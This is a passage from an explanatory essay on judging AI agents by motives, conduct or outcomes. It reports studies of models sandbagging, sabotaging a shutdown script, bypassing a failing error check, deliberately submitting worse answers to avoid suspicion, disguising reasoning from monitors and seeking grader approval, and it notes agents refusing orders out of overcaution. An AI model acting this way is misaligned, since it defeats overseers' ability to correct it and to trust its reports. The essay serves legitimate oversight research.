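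Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise to see whether newer models behaved the same way. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had concluded, this time correctly, that something about the situation was fake. The test therefore shows that the newer models are less willing to cause harm when they think a situation is fake, but not necessarily that they are safer in real situations.

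According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in separate testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access in those runs, so the problem did not depend on a false statement that there was none.

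Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents. One type of offline monitor, which reviews transcripts after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning persuaded it that no real harm was occurring. The monitor did much better when it could see only the actions and their results. The AI reviewers in METR's investigation at OpenAI had made a similar mistake when they adopted the attacking agents' point of view.

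### Testing the innocent explanation

*If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* uses the term "model forensics" for investigations into why a model did something worrying. Its example is an agent that deletes the code used to monitor it. If the agent was confused, perhaps because it was trying to make a program run faster, the developer can fix the problem with a simple filter that requires approval for deletions. If the agent was trying to escape monitoring, it will look for a way around the filter.

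The post calls a harmful act misalignment if the AI system knew it was going against the user's intent, and a mistake if it did not realise it was causing harm. It then lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation. Mythos 5 does not fit neatly into either category, because it had the evidence it needed but reasoned its way out of the right conclusion.

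Singh, Kroiz, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) practised this kind of investigation on open models, and *Model Incrimination* sets out the method in two steps:

1. Read the chain of thought to form hypotheses about why the model acted as it did. The reasoning may be misleading, but it often suggests explanations that an investigator would not have thought of.
2. Work out what each hypothesis predicts, then change the prompt or the environment and see whether the prediction comes true.

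Since investigators cannot check their answer against the true motive, they look for several different experiments that point the same way.

In one case, Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic error check to a piece of software and then save its work. The check found many old errors and blocked the save. In 13 per cent of runs, Kimi bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors, and its reasoning included remarks about how much work the errors would be. If it was avoiding effort, it should have taken the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors, and it did. If it thought it was not supposed to fix them, it should sometimes have said so when asked about the same situation as an outsider, but it never did.

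The investigators concluded that Kimi was avoiding work. They tested whether it also knew that the user would disapprove by letting it choose how thoroughly its changes would be reviewed. It was no more likely to choose a narrow review when it had taken the shortcut than when it hadn't. This is weak evidence that Kimi didn't know, because it may have suspected a test or failed to see that a narrow review would hide what it had done.

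In another case, Kimi K2.5 was improving an email to investors when it discovered that the company's main customer used its product for mass surveillance. It warned the investors 65 per cent of the time. When Singh and colleagues removed the ethical concerns from the company's documents, the figure fell to 35 per cent, a far larger drop than any other single change caused. Yet ethics was not the reason Kimi gave most often, so a judge that simply counted the reasons in its explanations would have missed the most important one. Kimi was also much more likely to disclose the problem to the company's board (88 per cent) than to a regulator (23 per cent) or landlords (11 per cent), so its decision also seemed to depend on who stood to lose money.

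Testing one factor at a time can also mislead. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden made little difference at first, but it cut the warnings from 19 to 3 per cent once the investigators had removed several other reasons for concern. A judge that changed only the country would have concluded that it did not matter.

### When a model resists being shut down

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reinvestigated behaviour that looked like a wish to survive. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, had reported that models working through maths problems sometimes sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down. Google DeepMind recreated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, and told it in advance to allow the shutdown. The model complied immediately in 84 per cent of 1,000 runs. In the other runs, it looked for a way to finish its maths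 or save its answers, and sometimes tried to disable the script.

The researchers then made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the maths. Compliance rose to 100 per cent, and stayed there when they told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 of their runs too. Palisade's clearer instructions had not completely removed the resistance, and Google DeepMind found that they worked less well than its own instructions. No failures in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent.

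In a further test, the researchers asked for the shutdown only after the models had submitted their answers, and all three models always complied. This suggests that the models had resisted earlier in order to finish the maths. The test closely resembles the one that Ward and colleagues proposed.

A critic replied to Google DeepMind that this is exactly what people worry about, because almost any task is easier to finish if nobody turns the agent off, so an agent can resist shutdown without valuing survival itself. On this view, the clearer instructions outweighed that reasoning but did not remove it. Someone who disagreed answered that wanting to finish one task is different from a general drive to survive, and that the experiment gives no evidence of such a drive.

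Both sides can agree that the immediate intention was to finish the maths and still disagree about what that intention predicts. A buyer faces a similar problem when a supplier's agent disables a file check to meet a deadline. The agent may stop if told that the check matters more than the deadline, but next time it may bypass some other obstacle that nobody mentioned.

### Was o3 confused?

In the most detailed dispute about these methods, both sides relied on reruns. A test document stated that if models scored above 50 per cent in arithmetic, their developers would not deploy them and would remove their knowledge of the subject. Some models then sandbagged by giving wrong answers on purpose. They may have been trying to avoid those consequences, or they may have read the document as an instruction to do badly.

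Singh's team first studied DeepSeek R1, whose reasoning supported the second explanation, that the model was confused. They tested two sets of changes meant to remove the confusion without telling the model to do its best. One added a note that the developers had meant to remove the policy from the documents models could see, though it still applied. The other removed a sentence about deployment from the prompt, made the document longer and marked the policy as meant for developers. Each set stopped R1 from sandbagging. The same changes also stopped o3, and the team wrote that confusion explained nearly all of both models' behaviour.

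A researcher who had worked on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, an earlier study of o3, objected to the explanation that o3 was confused about what a threshold meant. In that study, o3 sandbagged when the document said a high score would affect its deployment or its abilities, but not when the document gave other consequences. If o3 had been confused about the threshold, those other versions should have confused it too.

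One of Singh's team replied that the prompt opened with a sentence about the user wanting to see whether the model could be deployed, so only a warning about deployment would conflict with it and be confusing. The critic then reported results from prompts without that sentence, with 200 runs for each version. With many of these prompts, o3 still did significantly worse when a high score threatened its deployment or knowledge, but showed no significant drop with the other consequences. The team member agreed that this answered the objection and said the original conclusion about o3 had been too strong.

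The critic and the team still disagreed about what the changes had shown. The critic argued that some change can almost always make misbehaviour disappear, even in a model trained to sandbag, so its disappearance should not reassure anyone. The team replied that they had designed the changes for R1 and applied them to o3 without adjustment, rather than searching for one that worked.

That reply answers the charge of picking a favourable result, but an edit can still remove deliberate sandbagging by accident. Suppose an edit stops 95 per cent of confused models and 60 per cent of deliberate sandbaggers. A judge that thought the two equally likely should put the chance of confusion at only 61 per cent after seeing the edit work. If the edit stopped just 10 per cent of deliberate sandbaggers, the chance would be 90 per cent. To learn how often the edit stops deliberate sandbaggers, a judge would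 have to try it on models trained to sandbag deliberately. The critic wanted contests of this sort, in which one team hides a motive and another tries to find it.

The evidence now favours the view that o3 had at least some wish to avoid the consequences, which is all the critic claimed. The episode also shows that it is risky to apply a verdict about one model to another, since R1 may well have been confused even though o3 was not, or only partly.

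### Who can investigate

These methods take a lot of work. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident. It then searched roughly 481 million and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage of that search flagged. All of this was just to find the incidents, before anyone could study the motives behind them. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* warns that a monitor with many false alarms would make such investigations impractical. It also says investigators need saved transcripts and files, and a way to recreate the situation the model acted in. If the agent dealt with live outside services, they may have to simulate the replies.

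A developer can usually meet these conditions for its own models. The company that runs an agent may also be able to rerun it, if the company has kept good records and the developer still offers the same version. A trading partner can do much less. The buyer can ask the supplier's agent why the measurements were wrong, but it can't return the agent to the moment before it sent the file. It could rent the same model and try to recreate the order, but it wouldn't have the supplier's instructions, tools or earlier messages, which might be what caused the problem. It could also vary its next few orders, for example by mentioning that its software now checks every file, but the supplier may have changed the agent by then, and each trial would use up a real order.

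A marketplace could help by requiring suppliers to keep transcripts and allow reruns after a serious loss. It would then have to decide whom to trust with the investigation, since a developer investigating its own model has a reason to find an innocent explanation. Anthropic's second assessment is more credible because it was harsher than the first, but Anthropic still chose the experiments.

Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks. METR had apparently published no findings on them by early December 2026. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, covers a different document, Anthropic's own report, and relies on that report alone. Anthropic had the right to block publication but removed nothing.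 An outside investigator with that little access could question a developer's reasoning about a motive but could not rerun the model to test it.

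## How each rule changes the behaviour of the agents judged

A rule of judgement gives agents a reason to do whatever earns a good verdict, which may differ from what the judge wanted. If a marketplace fines suppliers for ruined batches, they should ruin fewer, but they may also fail to report some of the batches they do ruin.

An AI agent can respond to that incentive without planning to. If a developer trains the supplier's agent on the marketplace's verdicts, training strengthens whatever behaviour earned favourable verdicts, whether careful checking or persuasive excuses. The supplier can also rewrite its agent's instructions after a fine, and buyers can move their orders to agents with better ratings. An agent that has read the marketplace's rules can also adapt to them during an order.

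### What an excuse is worth

Judging by intentions gives agents a reason to look well-meaning. Players could not fake good intentions in the noisy prisoner's dilemma when they saw each other's real choices. In *I’m just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) ran a similar game in which players could only announce their intentions. The computer again reversed one choice in eight. Each player sent a message saying which move they had chosen, and the partner saw it next to the action the computer carried out. Players could lie without penalty. The benefit of cooperation was 1.5 times its cost in one version and twice its cost in the other, and control groups played both versions without messages. The experiment had 312 participants in Nottingham.

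In the table, an excuse means that a player's action was a defection but the message claimed that the player had meant to cooperate.

| | Benefit 1.5 times the cost | Benefit twice the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated in the first round, without messages | 39% | 47% |
| Cooperated in the first round, with messages | 28% | 60% |
| Messages that matched the player's choice | 68% | 78% |
| Excuses that were true | 8% | 24% |

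Messages raised cooperation when the benefit was high and seem to have lowered it when the benefit was low. The fall is less certain than the rise because it was only marginally significant in the first round, and the drop from 25 to 21 per cent over all rounds could easily be chance.

People who chose to defect admitted it roughly 60 per cent of the time in both versions. Excuses were more often true in the high-benefit version because more people were trying to cooperate, so a larger share of defections were accidents, but three excuses in four were still lies.

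Arechar and colleagues suggest that with the high benefit, players could already sustain cooperation if they trusted each other, and the messages made them more willing to risk cooperating. With the low benefit, simple cooperative strategies were not stable, so a claim of good intentions was hard to believe and may have made players more suspicious. Earnings fit this explanation. With the low benefit, players who usually opened by defecting and lying about it earned 0.43 points per round, while everyone else averaged 0.24. With the high benefit, those who usually opened with honest cooperation earned 0.95, against 0.85 for the rest.

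Players did not accept excuses indefinitely. With the high benefit, they cooperated 52 per cent of the time after an excuse if the partner had cooperated in the previous round, but only 16 per cent of the time if the partner had made the same excuse in that round too. Bayes' rule supports this. If a player thinks a partner is equally likely to be someone who always tries to cooperate or someone who always defects and lies, a cooperative action followed by an excuse leaves the odds even, because its probability is 7/8 × 1/8 for the first type and 1/8 × 7/8 for the second. Two excuses in a row have a probability of 1/64 for the first type and 49/64 for the second, which leaves only a 2 per cent chance that the partner is honest.

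A supplier's agent that blames a network fault is making the same sort of claim. The buyer has more reason to believe it if the supplier stands to earn more from future orders than from cheating on this one, and less reason each time the agent repeats it. AI agents may also lie more readily than these participants did. Among people who always defected, more admitted it than lied, although lying paid better. Arechar and colleagues think some people may find lying unpleasant. An agent trained only to get results may have no such reluctance.

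The same incentive affects the reasoning an agent writes for itself, if a judge reads it. Penalising bad reasoning in training can hide it rather than remove it. In the incident at OpenAI, agents that expected a check on how they had reached their answers tried to make their records look legitimate. This matters most when the judge has little other evidence. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitors may miss misbehaviour if they have to rely mainly on the reasoning to spot it.

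### Refused orders and hidden losses

An agent judged by its outcomes can ignore how its reasoning looks, but it can still avoid a bad verdict in other ways, most simply by refusing work. With one check, an order costs $150, including the check and the expected harm. Suppose that, before these costs, the supplier earns $100 from the order and the buyer gains $400. The order is worth making because the combined gain of $500 far exceeds the cost, but a supplier that pays for the check and every ruined batch would lose $50 on average, so it would turn the order down.

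If an agent in training gets a small reward for delivering a file and a large penalty for a ruined batch, it may learn to refuse every difficult order. It cannot renegotiate its reward, whereas a company could ask for a higher price. A developer can reduce the agent's over-caution by also rewarding it for the buyer's gain.

Hiding a loss is worse, because it also prevents anyone from fixing the cause. Raising fines to allow for untraced losses makes hiding more attractive. Suppose a supplier can afford the earlier fine of $160,000 for each traced batch. If its agent deletes a log and halves the one-in-four chance of tracing, the expected fine falls from $40,000 to $20,000. If the fine were $40,000, deleting the log would save only $5,000.

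The marketplace could charge slightly less than $20,000 to suppliers that report their own bad files. That would reveal the losses, but suppliers would still pay for less than half the harm they caused. It would be better for the marketplace to keep its own copy of the logs, which the agent couldn't delete. An agent that warns the buyer before the metal is cut prevents most of the loss, but it has little reason to do so if the marketplace charges as much for a warning as for a ruined batch.

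An agent can also improve the measured result without improving the real one. If the marketplace counts only the losses that buyers report within 30 days, errors that make parts fail after two months will not lower the agent's score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a version of Claude Mythos that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A judge that saw only the score would have had less reason to investigate than if the model had copied the answers.

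### Agents that aim at the verdict

An agent whose real aim was a favourable verdict would readily use these tricks. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. They count anything that scores the model as a grader, including monitors that watch it work. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards proper work, a model that aims for the grader's approval behaves the same as one that aims to do the job properly.

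To separate the two, the researchers gave models false beliefs that put the grader in conflict with someone else:

1. They wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader wants one thing and another party wants the opposite. The other party might be the model's users or OpenAI's leadership.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents that swapped the two preferences.
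3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

If $f$ is a behaviour, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the other party, the gap is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The first term is how often the model does $f$ when it believes that the grader wants $f$ and the other party does not. The second is how often it does $f$ when it believes the reverse. A positive gap means that the model favours the grader's wishes over the other party's.

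The experiment only works if the grader and the users want different things. In early trials, the researchers described only one party's preference, and models inferred that the other parties shared it, so a model that followed the grader might have been trying to help its users. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. When they stated them in a prompt to GPT-5.5, it treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code that users wanted.

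To check the method, researchers trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a high score. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The early version broke it 40 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

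The researchers found the same trend in harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of the model sided more with the grader, although the trend was stronger in some sets than in others. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the model's preferences changed comparatively little during training.

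These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the figures do not describe the model that OpenAI released. The effect may also not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with the open model Olmo 3 during a course and did not find it.

Where the effect occurs, it matters for every rule, because a judge of intentions or conduct is also a grader. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An agent like this could behave well under a marketplace's rule and still cheat wherever it thought the rule did not apply. Højmark and colleagues warn that penalties in training may be limited in the same way, teaching a model what earns reward in particular settings without changing its goals.

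Developers train models on ever more kinds of work, which may encourage reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, which reasons from a simple mathematical model, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. For example, a trick for one file format earns a reward only when that format comes up, while working out what the grader rewards may help with every task. In 1,000 training runs on a single format, either approach could earn a reward every time. If the developer spreads those runs evenly over 100 formats, the trick could earn a reward in only ten runs, while working out what the grader rewards could still earn one in all 1,000.

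In the *Physics of RL* model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, as long as training is varied enough. But wanting to do the job well also helps with every task, so variety alone does not favour reward-seeking over honest work. Training favours reward-seeking only if the grader sometimes rewards something other than doing the job well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that training could favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help test such arguments.

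### Checks for show

Judging conduct avoids punishing agents for bad luck, but an agent can appear to take care without doing so. Suppose a marketplace fines a supplier $700 whenever the log shows no check. A real check costs $50. Running the checking tool on an empty file might cost $1 and leave the same entry in the log. The supplier saves $49, the marketplace records that it took care, and the buyer still has a 2 per cent chance of a ruined batch.

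Inspecting the supplier's files would seldom expose a faked check, since 98 per cent of unchecked files are sound anyway. It would work better for the marketplace to secretly order conversions that it knows will come out garbled, and see whether the supplier's agent notices. On the earlier figures, a real check catches seven bad files in eight. If the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones and each miss is independent, an agent that checks properly would miss three in a row about once in 512 times, while an agent that fakes the check would miss all three every time. This works only if the agent cannot tell which orders are tests, and GPT-5.5 has recognised one test.

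The opposite problem is that agents may take precautions that protect themselves more than the buyer. A second check costs $200 and prevents only $80 of expected harm. If the supplier thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the marketplace will fine it $700 for skipping the check, it will pay $200 to avoid an expected fine of $210. An agent might also attach a warning to every file or ask a person to approve every step. Warnings on every file would not help buyers decide which ones to test, and a person who gets 500 requests a day will probably stop reading them.

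A precise list of required checks would stop the supplier from having to guess, but it would also make the checks easier to fake. The marketplace could publish what it expects of suppliers and keep its test orders secret.

### Verdicts that feed back

The pressure to game a rule depends on how the verdicts are used. It is greatest when developers use them to train the agent, because they may adjust it after thousands of verdicts, each time favouring whatever scored well. Ratings and fines usually act more slowly, through the decisions of buyers, suppliers and developers. If an investigator's verdict never reaches any of them, it puts no pressure on the agent's later behaviour.

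A developer that uses a test only to choose which model to release creates some pressure towards hidden misbehaviour, but much less than training does. Suppose it has ten candidates, of which four behave well, five misbehave openly and one misbehaves in secret. A test that rejects the five raises the share that misbehaves in secret from 10 to 20 per cent, but it is still worth using because it also raises the share that behaves well from 40 to 80 per cent. If the developer instead trained all ten to pass the test, some of the five might learn to hide their misbehaviour.

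A developer therefore has good reason to keep some evidence out of training. It could train an agent on the results of the agent's work and leave the chain of thought for investigators to read. It also has reason to keep reruns out of training, because an agent trained on them might learn to behave well only when a transcript looked edited.

An agent may still try to please a judge whose verdicts are kept out of training, because it may have learned to look for graders in earlier training. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. The supplier's agent could likewise write its explanations for an imagined judge.

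### Finding out which rule agents game least

To compare the rules fairly, researchers could train copies of the same model on the same work under different judges. One judge would score the agent's apparent motives, another the buyers' reported losses, and a third the checks recorded in the log. The researchers would also inspect every file and keep the results out of training. If an agent's score rose without a matching improvement in the inspection results, that would indicate gaming.

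For example, suppose 30 files in every 1,000 are bad before training. After training under the outcome judge, buyers report ten losses per 1,000 files, but inspectors find 25 bad files. The number of bad files appears to fall by 20 but actually falls by five, so three-quarters of the apparent improvement is illusory. After training under the conduct judge, five files per 1,000 appear bad from the logs, but inspectors find 15. The apparent fall is 25 and the real fall is 15, so 40 per cent of the apparent improvement is illusory. In this invented example, the agents gamed the conduct rule less.

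To find out whether the intention judge had read motives correctly, the researchers would need to plant a motive in some agents, for example by rewarding them for selling replacement parts, and test whether the judge still detected it as training went on. Inspecting files would not show this. The researchers could also swap the agents' beliefs about what each judge rewards, as Højmark and colleagues did, and repeat the comparison with verdicts that never reach the agents. The different results for o3 and Olmo 3 are a reason to test several model families.

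The researchers should also count completed orders, because an agent could avoid sending bad files by refusing every order. A marketplace could run a cheaper version of the comparison by moving a random half of its suppliers to a new rule and secretly inspecting files from both halves. That would measure how suppliers and their agents respond together, including any changes the suppliers make to their agents' instructions.

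## How much weight to give each kind of evidence

Agents can game any single kind of evidence, so a judge has good reason to use several. A buyer who has a ruined batch, a log and an inference about the motives of the supplier's agent must then decide how much weight to give each. Economists and statisticians have rules for setting these weights, which turn part of the dispute between intentions and outcomes into a calculation.

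### Evidence that deserves some weight

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked when an employer who cannot see how hard someone works should use evidence beyond the final result. His answer, which economists call the informativeness principle, is that an extra signal is worth using if and only if it adds information about what the agent did. Let $x$ be the result, $y$ the extra signal and $a$ the agent's action. The signal adds nothing if the probability of seeing $x$ and $y$ together has the form

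$$f(x, y; a) = g(x, y)\,h(x, a)$$

Here the action affects only $h$, which does not contain $y$, so anyone who knows the result learns nothing more about the action from the signal. In every other case the signal deserves some weight, however noisy it is. The action could also be the choice of whether to send a file intact or alter it, so a judge that completely ignores either motives or results usually wastes information.

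The principle also excludes some evidence that people tend to use. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström describes a householder who can take precautions against a break-in but cannot affect how much the burglars steal. The break-in is evidence about the precautions, but the size of the loss is not. Similarly, if a bad file costs one buyer $40,000 and another $4,000 only because the first had more metal to cut, the two losses are equally good evidence about the supplier's agent.

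Evidence about something other than the agent can count too. Holmström's 1979 paper describes a repairman whose machine breaks down, either in a part he maintains or in one he can't control. He should earn more if the fault was in the part he can't control. Similarly, a network log showing a fault would help the supplier's agent, as would news that other suppliers' files had arrived damaged that day.

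According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, many economists consider the informativeness principle the most robust result in their work on incentives, although its original version depends on a technical assumption. Dye and Sridharan (2005), in *Moral Hazard Severity and Contract Design*, found an exception. When an agent must both produce a project and report honestly that it is ready, the best contract also depends on how severe the conflict of interest is. The principle also does not specify how much weight a signal deserves.

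### Combining a loss with a motive reading

Bayes' rule gives the weight. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. If $H$ means that the agent is hostile and $E$ is the evidence, then

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

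The last term, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the agent is hostile than if it is honest.

Suppose that 2 per cent of a buyer's possible partners are hostile. Hostile partners ruin 50 per cent of jobs, and honest ones ruin 5 per cent. The buyer's AI system infers motives and flags 80 per cent of hostile partners and 5 per cent of honest ones. These numbers are illustrative. The best auditors in Hall and Thompson's tests were about as accurate at detecting sandbagging as this system is at detecting hostility, but inferring motives is probably harder.

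The odds that an agent is hostile start at 2 to 98, or 1/49. A ruined batch is ten times as likely from a hostile agent, so it raises the odds to 10/49, a probability of 17 per cent. A flag is 16 times as likely for a hostile agent, so a flag after a ruined batch raises the odds to 160/49, a probability of 77 per cent. If the reader does not flag the agent, the buyer multiplies the odds by 0.20/0.95 instead of 16, and the probability after a ruined batch falls to 4 per cent. If the reader flags an agent whose file was sound, the probability is 15 per cent.

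In this example, the motive reading should get somewhat more weight than the outcome, but only because of the reader's accuracy. If the reader flagged 20 per cent of honest agents, a flag would multiply the odds by four, and the ruined batch would be the stronger evidence.

### When to drop a partner

A probability of 17 per cent does not tell the buyer what to do. That depends on the cost of each mistake. Let $p$ be the probability that the partner is hostile, $c$ the cost of dropping an honest partner and $h$ the cost of keeping a hostile one. Dropping the partner has an expected cost of $(1-p)c$, and keeping it has an expected cost of $ph$. The buyer should therefore drop the partner when

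$$p > \frac{c}{c+h}$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) applies the same reasoning to trials. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 90 per cent. For a buyer, keeping a hostile partner is usually worse than losing an honest one. If it is four times as bad, the buyer should drop a partner when the probability that the partner is hostile is above 20 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent.

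| Evidence | Probability that the partner is hostile | Threshold of 20% | Threshold of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruined batch, no motive reading | 17% | Keep | Drop |
| Ruined batch and a flag | 77% | Drop | Drop |
| Ruined batch, reader finds nothing | 4% | Keep | Drop |
| Sound batch and a flag | 15% | Keep | Drop |
| Sound batch, reader finds nothing | 0.2% | Keep | Keep |

The buyer should drop a partner only if it has both a loss and a flag when the stakes are moderate, but either is enough when they are very high. So two buyers with different stakes can reasonably treat the same supplier's agent differently, even if they agree about what it did and intended.

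The lower threshold is below 2 per cent, the share of partners who are hostile, so the buyer should turn away every newcomer before learning anything about it, even though 49 in 50 are honest. Legal philosophers discuss a similar puzzle in which only 499 of the 1,000 spectators at a rodeo paid. Any given spectator probably did not pay, yet most people think the organisers should not win a lawsuit against one on that basis alone. Refusing to trade is less serious than a finding of guilt, but it is still hard on honest newcomers. The buyer could give them a chance to trade by reading their motives first, since a reading that found no hostile motive would lower the probability that a newcomer is hostile from 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

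### When a motive reading is worth its cost

Holmström's principle leaves out the effort of gathering evidence, which can be large when the evidence concerns an agent's motives. His 1979 paper suggests investigating only after a bad result. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for customers who pay AI providers by performance. The customer starts with a cheap check, such as the length of an answer or a few tests of a program, and pays for a thorough evaluation only if the first result makes it worthwhile. In the paper's experiments with question answering and coding, this worked better than a fixed amount of checking.

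Reading a partner's intentions helps the buyer only when the result could change its decision. Suppose losing an honest partner costs $10,000 and keeping a hostile one costs $40,000. The buyer should then drop a partner only if the chance that it is hostile is above 20 per cent. After a ruined batch that chance is 17 per cent, so without a reading the buyer would keep the partner. A reading lets it drop most hostile partners while losing a few honest ones, which saves about $5,000 on average. After a sound batch, a reading saves nothing, because the buyer would keep the partner even if the reader flagged it as hostile.

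The opposite advice applies if keeping a hostile partner costs $990,000. The buyer will then drop any partner that ruins a batch, whatever its motives, so reading its motives afterwards cannot change the decision. But reading a newcomer's motives before the first order saves about $5,350 on average, because the buyer can accept newcomers it would otherwise turn away. Judges with a lot to lose should therefore focus on reading motives before anything has gone wrong.

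Even perfect evidence can cost too much. In an example from Saig and colleagues, good work costs the provider 1 and is worth 2 to the customer, but the customer must pay 1 for an inspection to tell good work from bad. The work and the inspection together cost 2, which is all the work is worth, so the customer gains nothing.

### When agents disguise their reasoning

The motive reader becomes much less useful if hostile agents learn to hide their motives. Suppose it now flags only 20 per cent of them and still flags 5 per cent of honest agents. After a ruined batch with no flag, the chance that the agent is hostile is then 15 per cent, barely lower than the 17 per cent after the ruined batch alone. A buyer that did not know hostile agents were hiding their motives would still put the chance at 4 per cent.

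A flag is still useful because a hostile agent is four times as likely as any other to trigger one. A flag and a ruined batch together raise the probability that the partner is hostile to 45 per cent, which is above the 20 per cent threshold for dropping it. The judge should therefore give a clean reading less weight than a flag. The high-stakes buyer would also have to stop accepting newcomers, because a clean reading would now lower the probability only from 2 to 1.7 per cent.

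Agents may disguise their intentions more when the judge relies more on inferring them. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study a decision-maker who uses data that people can manipulate, as a bank does with credit scores. The more weight the bank gives the score, the more effort borrowers put into raising it, and the less it shows about them. In their illustration, a bank that ignores this problem gives the score a weight of 1, while a bank that keeps adjusting the weight to fit borrowers' behaviour settles at 0.7.

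Frankel and Kartik prove that the bank should commit to an even lower weight, such as 0.6. Setting the weight slightly below the best-fitting one barely reduces accuracy, but it gives borrowers less reason to manipulate the score, so the score becomes more informative. The bank will then be tempted to raise the weight again, because the better data would justify about 0.75.

A marketplace could likewise announce that it will give clean reasoning less weight than the reader's current accuracy would justify. This would be harder for a single buyer, since agents may not change their behaviour for one customer. The argument also assumes that some agents are better at manipulation than others for reasons unrelated to what the judge wants to know. If honest agents always found it easier to look honest, the judge could still tell them from dishonest ones.

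### What a long record shows

Outcomes become much stronger evidence as they accumulate. Suppose a partner has ruined five batches in ten jobs and the buyer has no motive reading. Each ruined batch multiplies the odds of hostility by 10, and each sound one multiplies them by 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53. The odds are then

$$\frac{1}{49} \times 10^5 \times \left(\frac{0.50}{0.95}\right)^5 \approx 82$$

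The probability is about 99 per cent. It would be 81 per cent with four ruined batches in ten, 19 per cent with three, and less than 0.1 per cent with one.

A buyer that reviewed each partner after ten jobs, and dropped those with at least four ruined batches, would catch 83 per cent of hostile partners and wrongly drop about one honest partner in a thousand. The motive reader does worse with a single reading. But a hostile partner would ruin five batches on average before the review, costing $200,000 at $40,000 each. Five losses may be acceptable if each is $40, but not if the first could close the factory. The calculation also assumes that hostile partners cause harm at a steady rate, but a saboteur might wait for one very large order.

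Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses*, reached a similar conclusion about acts that may be accidental, such as leaving income off a tax return. If someone can repeat the act many times, the authority can forgive each case until the person's record is unreasonably bad. Suppose honest people commit the act by accident at a rate $\alpha$. After $t$ periods, the authority punishes a new offence only if the past rate exceeds

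$$\alpha + \sqrt{\frac{2k\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\ln\ln t}{t}}$$

where $k$ is any number greater than 1. With an accident rate of 5 per cent and $k$ at 1.1, the limit is about 9 per cent after 100 jobs and 5.5 per cent after 10,000. Honest people are then almost certain to face only a limited number of punishments over an endless series, and deliberate offenders gain nothing in the long run.

The allowance for bad luck has to shrink over time, or an offender could exploit it, as a partner could exploit Peysakhovich and Lerer's fixed threshold. The policy works only for a long series of small offences. Rubinstein writes that for a single grave act such as murder, one must simply decide whether it is worse to risk an injustice or to weaken deterrence.

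### Carelessness and shared causes

So far, all honest partners have been equally reliable, but the results change a great deal if some are careless. Suppose that 2 per cent of partners are hostile as before, 10 per cent are honest but careless and ruin 30 per cent of their jobs, and the remaining 88 per cent are honest and careful and ruin just over 2 per cent. Honest partners still ruin 5 per cent of their jobs on average, so one ruined batch still means a 17 per cent chance of hostility. But after five ruined batches in ten jobs, the chance that the partner is hostile is only 32 per cent, down from 99 per cent, and the chance that it is careless is 68 per cent.

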